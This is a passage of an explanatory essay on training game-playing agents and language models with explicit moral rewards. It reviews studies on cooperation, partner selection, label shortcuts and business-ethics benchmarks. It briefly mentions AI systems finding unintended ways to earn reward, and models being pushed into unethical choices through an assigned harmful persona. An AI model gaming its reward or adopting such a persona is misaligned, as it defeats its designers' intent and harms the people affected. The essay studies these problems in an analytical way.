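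Punishment would also not deter the partners that the Deontological agents preferred, because neither the Aggression agent nor the Anti-Utilitarian agent learns from its own game reward. The Aggression agent gets its 5 points for defecting whether or not the other player retaliates, and the Anti-Utilitarian agent does best when both players defect. Retaliation would have reduced what they took from the Deontological agents, but it would not have changed who chose them.

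### What keeps selfish agents cooperating

Retaliation can deter a Selfish agent, because that agent learns from its own points. This probably explains why Selfish agents came to cooperate in the 2019 study but mostly defected in the 2024 one. In the 2019 study, every victim was also selfish and gained a point by retaliating. In the mixed populations, a Selfish agent can always find victims that never retaliate, such as the Utilitarian and Kindness agents. Tennant and colleagues did not run a population of sixteen Selfish agents, which would have tested this explanation directly.

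In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 selfish agents that chose their partners. Mutual cooperation spread when agents saw only each other's last move, because a defector could not tell an agent that always cooperates from one that retaliates. When agents could also see who each opponent was, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of games. Each exploiter then had to learn about only one victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to resist several exploiters.

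In Tennant and colleagues' set-up, each agent's last move always takes the same position in the selection network's input, so the network can learn to tell agents apart. This helps an exploiter more when some agents never retaliate.

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate without partner selection or moral rewards. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (October 2026), Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners who each played long repeated games against the whole population. An agent's strategy consisted of its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated (reciprocity) and its probability of cooperating after the other player defected (forgiveness). At each step, every agent adjusted both probabilities in the direction that most increased its own average payoff.

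When all the agents learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied widely around the same average, they settled on generous tit for tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections (here, about half). Their payoffs were then close to the best the group could achieve.

Wolfe and Plotkin trace the difference to the slow learners. At the start, every agent gains by cooperating less, and the fast learners soon defect almost always, while the slow learners have hardly changed their strategies. Surrounded by defectors, the slow learners gain by becoming less forgiving but gain almost nothing by becoming less reciprocal, so some of them reach a strategy close to tit for tat. If enough of these agents remain, the rest of the population gains by cooperating with them and learns to do so.

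Wolfe and Plotkin also derive a threshold that helps explain the 2024 results. A selfish agent gains from cooperating more often only if the other player is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. The difference in probability must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, the cost is 1 and the benefit 3, so the difference must exceed one third. For the trained Utilitarian, Deontological and Kindness agents, it is close to zero because they cooperate either way. An Equality agent does best by matching the other player's move, so it has a reason to cooperate more with recent cooperators, and it may have passed the threshold at times. The threshold assumes long games between the same two players, so it is only a rough guide to a population where partners change.

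Variety among the agents is not enough by itself. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed selfish learners whose pairs stay together only if both players cooperate. They proved that cooperation can start to spread under this rule if agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. For partnerships of at most two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

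benefit × variance − 2 × cost

where the variance measures how much the agents' cooperation rates differ. It cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half always defect. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the advantage is then −1.25, so selfish agents would still learn to defect. Longer partnerships make the condition easier to meet. In the 2024 experiment each choice of partner led to a single game, and an exploited agent could neither refuse the next one nor, in most cases, had any moral reason to want to.

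The simulations by Wolfe and Plotkin are much more idealized than the experiments by Tennant and colleagues. Their learners know exactly which change of strategy would help them most, some start out highly reciprocal, and none is indifferent to its own points. Wolfe and Plotkin also found that a little random noise in the learning could lead to cooperation even when all the learning rates were equal. But their study raises the question of whether differences in the speed of learning affected the results for the mixed populations. Tennant and colleagues gave every agent the same learning rate, yet the Utilitarian agents took longer to learn to cooperate than the Deontological ones, and the Anti-Utilitarian agents settled faster than the Utilitarian ones. Populations with different moral rewards therefore also differed in how quickly their members changed. Running sixteen Selfish agents with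 equal and then with unequal learning rates would help to separate the effect of learning speed from that of the moral rewards.

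## The same rewards in language models

The agents in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were trained only on the games they played. A language model already has habits from earlier training when it starts a game, and developers now usually shape its behavior with people's ratings of its answers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi argue that explicit moral formulas are useful for language models too.

### The case for stating the principle

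*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places methods for building morality into machines on a continuum. At one end, programmers write hard rules. Regulators can read these, but nobody can foresee every situation, and rules can conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck between two of its laws while its human colleagues are in danger. At the other end, a system infers values from human behaviour or text. It can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words, but it needs a lot of data and may find ways to earn reward that its designers never intended. Tennant and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which people state a principle and the agent learns from experience how to act on it.

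In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) direct their main criticism at reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rank a model's answers and the rankings become its reward. They object that this is expensive, that the result depends on who does the ranking, and that nobody states the values the model is meant to learn. A moral formula, by contrast, is cheap to apply and can be read by anyone.

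A readable reward doesn't guarantee a predictable agent, though. Agents trained on the Deontological formula in 2024 sought out defectors, even though the formula was just as readable then. Tennant and colleagues also acknowledge that developers have used human feedback to make models less toxic without having to define toxicity.

In their position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi concede that fixed moral rewards are simple and cannot adapt to different users. They propose combining them with reward models learned from users' preferences. The fixed rewards would keep the foundation transparent, while the learned reward models would adjust to each user.

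Moral rewards are hard to combine. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that moral objectives usually have no common scale, so a combined reward depends on how large each objective's values are. The 2023 agent that mixed equality and kindness had this problem and behaved like a pure Kindness agent even at equal weights. A learned reward would be harder to balance, because nobody could calculate its range from a formula.

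### Training a small model

For the 2025 experiment, Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They chose a small model because many agents will run on cheap devices. In the prompt, they labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not mention the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection. The prompt contained the payoff table from the 2024 experiments, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to answer with one label and no explanation.

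The researchers then fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on this one task. They used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded answers more likely in small steps. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original use of language. Each run had 1,000 episodes of five games against tit for tat, or three against a second model that was also learning. The researchers ran each version with five random seeds.

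The table shows the four rewards and the results against tit for tat. Any answer other than the two labels earned −6.

| Training | Reward for one game | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward | own points | to defect nearly 100 per cent of the time |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the other's last move was to cooperate; otherwise 0 | to avoid defecting against a cooperator nearly 100 per cent of the time, and to prefer cooperation generally |
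| Utilitarian | own points + other's points | to reach mutual cooperation |
| Game + Deontological | own points, minus 3 for defecting if the other's last move was to cooperate | to cooperate and defect equally often, but not to defect against a cooperator |

Against another learning model, the results were similar, except that the Utilitarian and combined versions defected slightly more.

The model trained on game reward earned little of it. Constant defection against tit for tat earns 1 point a round, while constant cooperation would have earned 3. The model probably learned to defect because the standard training software treats each prompt and answer separately. The reward for a move therefore doesn't include its effect on the next game, and the model learns whichever move scores higher in a single game.

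The combined reward is the first in the series to make an agent weigh its own points against a moral rule. Defecting against an opponent that has just cooperated gains 1 point but brings a 3-point penalty, so the model should cooperate. If the opponent has just defected, the penalty doesn't apply, so the model should defect for the extra point. This strategy is tit for tat, and it explains the even split between cooperation and defection. Each episode began with random last moves, after which two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, keep defecting or take turns exploiting each other, so on average they cooperate half the time.

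Combining a reward for game points with a penalty for breaking one rule probably produced the retaliation that the purely Deontological reward allows. Any penalty above 1 would have been enough to change which move earns the higher reward in a single game.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. They call this unlearning selfishness, meaning that it changes the model's priorities without removing any knowledge. By the end of training, these models cooperated less than those that had received moral rewards throughout, but in later tests the two groups played much alike. The comparison doesn't show whether the earlier selfish training has a lasting effect, since the retrained models had only half as much moral training.

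### Five games and a random opponent

To see whether the strategies carried over, the researchers tested the trained models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other games. They changed the action labels to "action3" and "action4" and used an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model received.

The Deontological models did well in every game, almost never defecting against a player who had just cooperated. The Utilitarian models nearly always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. In a conference presentation, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) conclude that norm-based policies generalise better than consequentialist ones.

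The Deontological rule was much easier to satisfy in this test than the Utilitarian goal, which requires a model to read each new payoff table. The rule ignores payoffs, so a model can satisfy it in a new game by doing what it did in the old one. Even the Utilitarian models did about as well as the Deontological ones on Deontological regret, because an agent that always cooperates cannot break the rule.

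The random opponent also affected the utilitarian scores. The next table shows the two players' average combined score when the opponent cooperates half the time, calculated from the published payoffs.

| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects | Highest total possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
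| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to match each other's move but prefer different matches. In Defective Coordination, they also need to match, and each player gets 4 points if both choose the move labelled "defect" and 1 point if both choose the one labelled "cooperate".

Against an opponent that moves at random, even a perfect utilitarian would fall short of the highest total by 10 per cent in Chicken, 17 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 31 per cent in the Stag Hunt and 50 per cent in the last two games. Tennant and colleagues found that all the models had less utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more in the other three games. The opponent's random moves are enough to produce that order.

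Always cooperating is the best utilitarian policy in three of the five games and ties for best in a fourth. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that maximises the total payoff from one that has simply learned to cooperate. In that game the Utilitarian models kept cooperating, averaging a total of 1 when 4 was possible. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone biased the models towards cooperation, which seems right. Cooperating always gives the higher total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models could earn the full reward without learning to compare totals.

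### A principle or a label?

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned to choose particular labels or the actions those labels stood for. They kept the original labels but swapped the meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The model trained on game reward then appeared very moral, and the morally trained models appeared less moral than before. The models had kept choosing the labels that training had rewarded, although the payoff table in the prompt showed what each label now meant.

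New labels did not cause this problem, but the ones used, "action3" and "action4", come in the same order as the old pair. Rearranging the payoff table usually made little difference either. However, when the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish models cooperated more than the moral ones. The models seem to have based their choices on position in the table as well as on the payoffs.

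Other prompts described the game differently. The models behaved much the same when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences. Their choices became closer to random when the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, or named the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving the payoffs. The moral models still leaned towards cooperation in both cases.

In the most revealing prompts, the models had to choose "action3" or "action4" in a game with another agent, with no payoffs or story. Most of the trained models gave one of these labels over 80 per cent of the time, and the Deontological model strongly preferred "action3". The labels had no meaning in these prompts, so the preference could not be moral. Tennant and colleagues accept that the model may simply have learned to pick the lower number.

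A habit of picking one label cannot fully explain the Deontological models' behavior. Against the random opponent, they cooperated after cooperation and mostly defected after defection, so their choices depended on the opponent's last move. But the prompt reported that move by its label, so the models could have produced the same pattern by copying the label. The 2024 agents, by contrast, had kept cooperating with defectors under the same rule.

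In the January 2026 invited talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*, Tennant describes language-model agents that "don't just follow rules, but internalize moral goals". The Gemma results don't establish that the model internalized moral goals. A better test would shuffle the labels and the layout of the table in every training game, so that only the payoffs and the opponent's behavior could guide the model. Tennant and colleagues propose more varied prompts and games as the next step.

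The experiment is limited to one small model and one training game. Designers also have to write a new reward for each environment, whereas human raters can judge answers on any subject. The researchers tried many pairs of labels and kept the pair that gave the most stable training. They left out occasional runs in which the model never produced a permitted label, including one in six of the early runs. The untrained model rarely produced a permitted label either, even when prompted to care about a moral value, so it gives no useful baseline for how moral Gemma was before training.

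### Larger models and written dilemmas

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, applied a similar mix of game and moral rewards to larger models. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with this mix made it much harder to push into unethical choices by assigning it a harmful persona, while training on game reward alone did not. The choices were in written scenarios, so the effect extended well beyond the game's labels. But the model's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 78 to 66.5 per cent, so it had not become better at ethics overall.

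In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) argue that it is hard to show from the 2025 transfer test that the model generalised, because the training was long and the test games were similar to the training games. They instead use written dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. For each dilemma, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist and choose between two actions. They then trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, one on each theory.

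A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other action. It could also earn up to 2 points for using the theory's vocabulary. A wrong choice therefore earned at most 1 point in total, less than the 3 points for a right choice that used none of the vocabulary. Training used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and the test used 50 new ones.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score in training |
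|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores show how strongly a model favours one theory over the other two, but the scale exaggerates small differences, so a score of 0.964 does not mean 96 per cent of the model's choices were utilitarian. An and Du also report the best result each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes an unstable model look better than it is. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then declined.

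An and Du think the virtue training failed because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. That can't be the whole explanation, because a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. Virtue may also be a poor fit for a method that treats one act as correct in each isolated dilemma. An and Du used Claude's reading of each theory as the target instead of a formula that anyone could check, though they covered a much wider range of situations than a payoff table can.

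### A Kantian formula for GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, kept an explicit formula and changed the way of teaching it. Building on the UCL work, they generated 400 worked examples for a selfish agent and 400 for a moral one, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate the reasoning and the answers. The selfish agent maximises its own expected points. The moral agent maximises

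(1 − κ) × own expected points + κ × own expected points if the other player used the same strategy

with κ set at 0.5. The second term asks how the agent would fare if others acted as it does. This is much closer to Kant's test than a fixed penalty for defecting against a cooperator.

Every example used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first, with different payoffs each time. When the first player cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated in return 98 per cent of the time before fine-tuning. The moral version did so 89 per cent of the time and the selfish version never did. The moral version's rate fell to 32 per cent with one set of payoffs, where exploitation gave the two players a total of 100 points and mutual cooperation gave only 90. With those payoffs, players would do better on average if the first always cooperated and the second always defected. The moral version had responded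 to the payoffs, which Gemma's Utilitarian version failed to do in Defective Coordination. One likely reason for the difference is that the payoffs varied in training, but GPT-4o is also a far more capable model and learned from written reasoning.

Fine-tuning did not always produce the behavior that the reward formula favored. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting was the better choice given its stated beliefs.

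Lu and colleagues also had pairs of models set prices as rival sellers. The moral pair charged the least, sometimes slightly below the normal competitive price of 1.47. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that moral preferences favour competition, but the Kantian term in their formula should push prices up, because when both sellers charge the same price, each earns most at the monopoly price of 1.93. The formula doesn't include customers. Perhaps GPT-4o learned a broader idea of fair dealing from the examples, which here gave customers lower prices than the formula would have.

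### When morality costs something

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that had no special moral training. Their simulation, MoralSim, sets the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared fund in business stories. For example, a company can break a contract with its partner, violate its users' privacy or sell a polluting product, and each option earns more than the moral choice.

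The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Every model behaved more morally with a story than without one, and less morally when low earnings could end the simulation early. Rewording the prompts changed scores by only about 2 percentage points in the two models tested this way, so the results don't seem to depend on exact phrasing.

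The figures depend on what counts as moral. Backmann and colleagues count only cooperation, and in the main experiments half of the opponents always defected. A model that played tit for tat would score about 50 per cent, though it would never break the norm behind the Deontological reward. This norm is a fair defence for a company whose partner has already broken their contract, but a poor one for a company that violates its users' privacy because a competitor does, since the users have done nothing wrong. The Deontological reward treats the two cases alike, because whether it penalises a defection depends only on the other player's last move.
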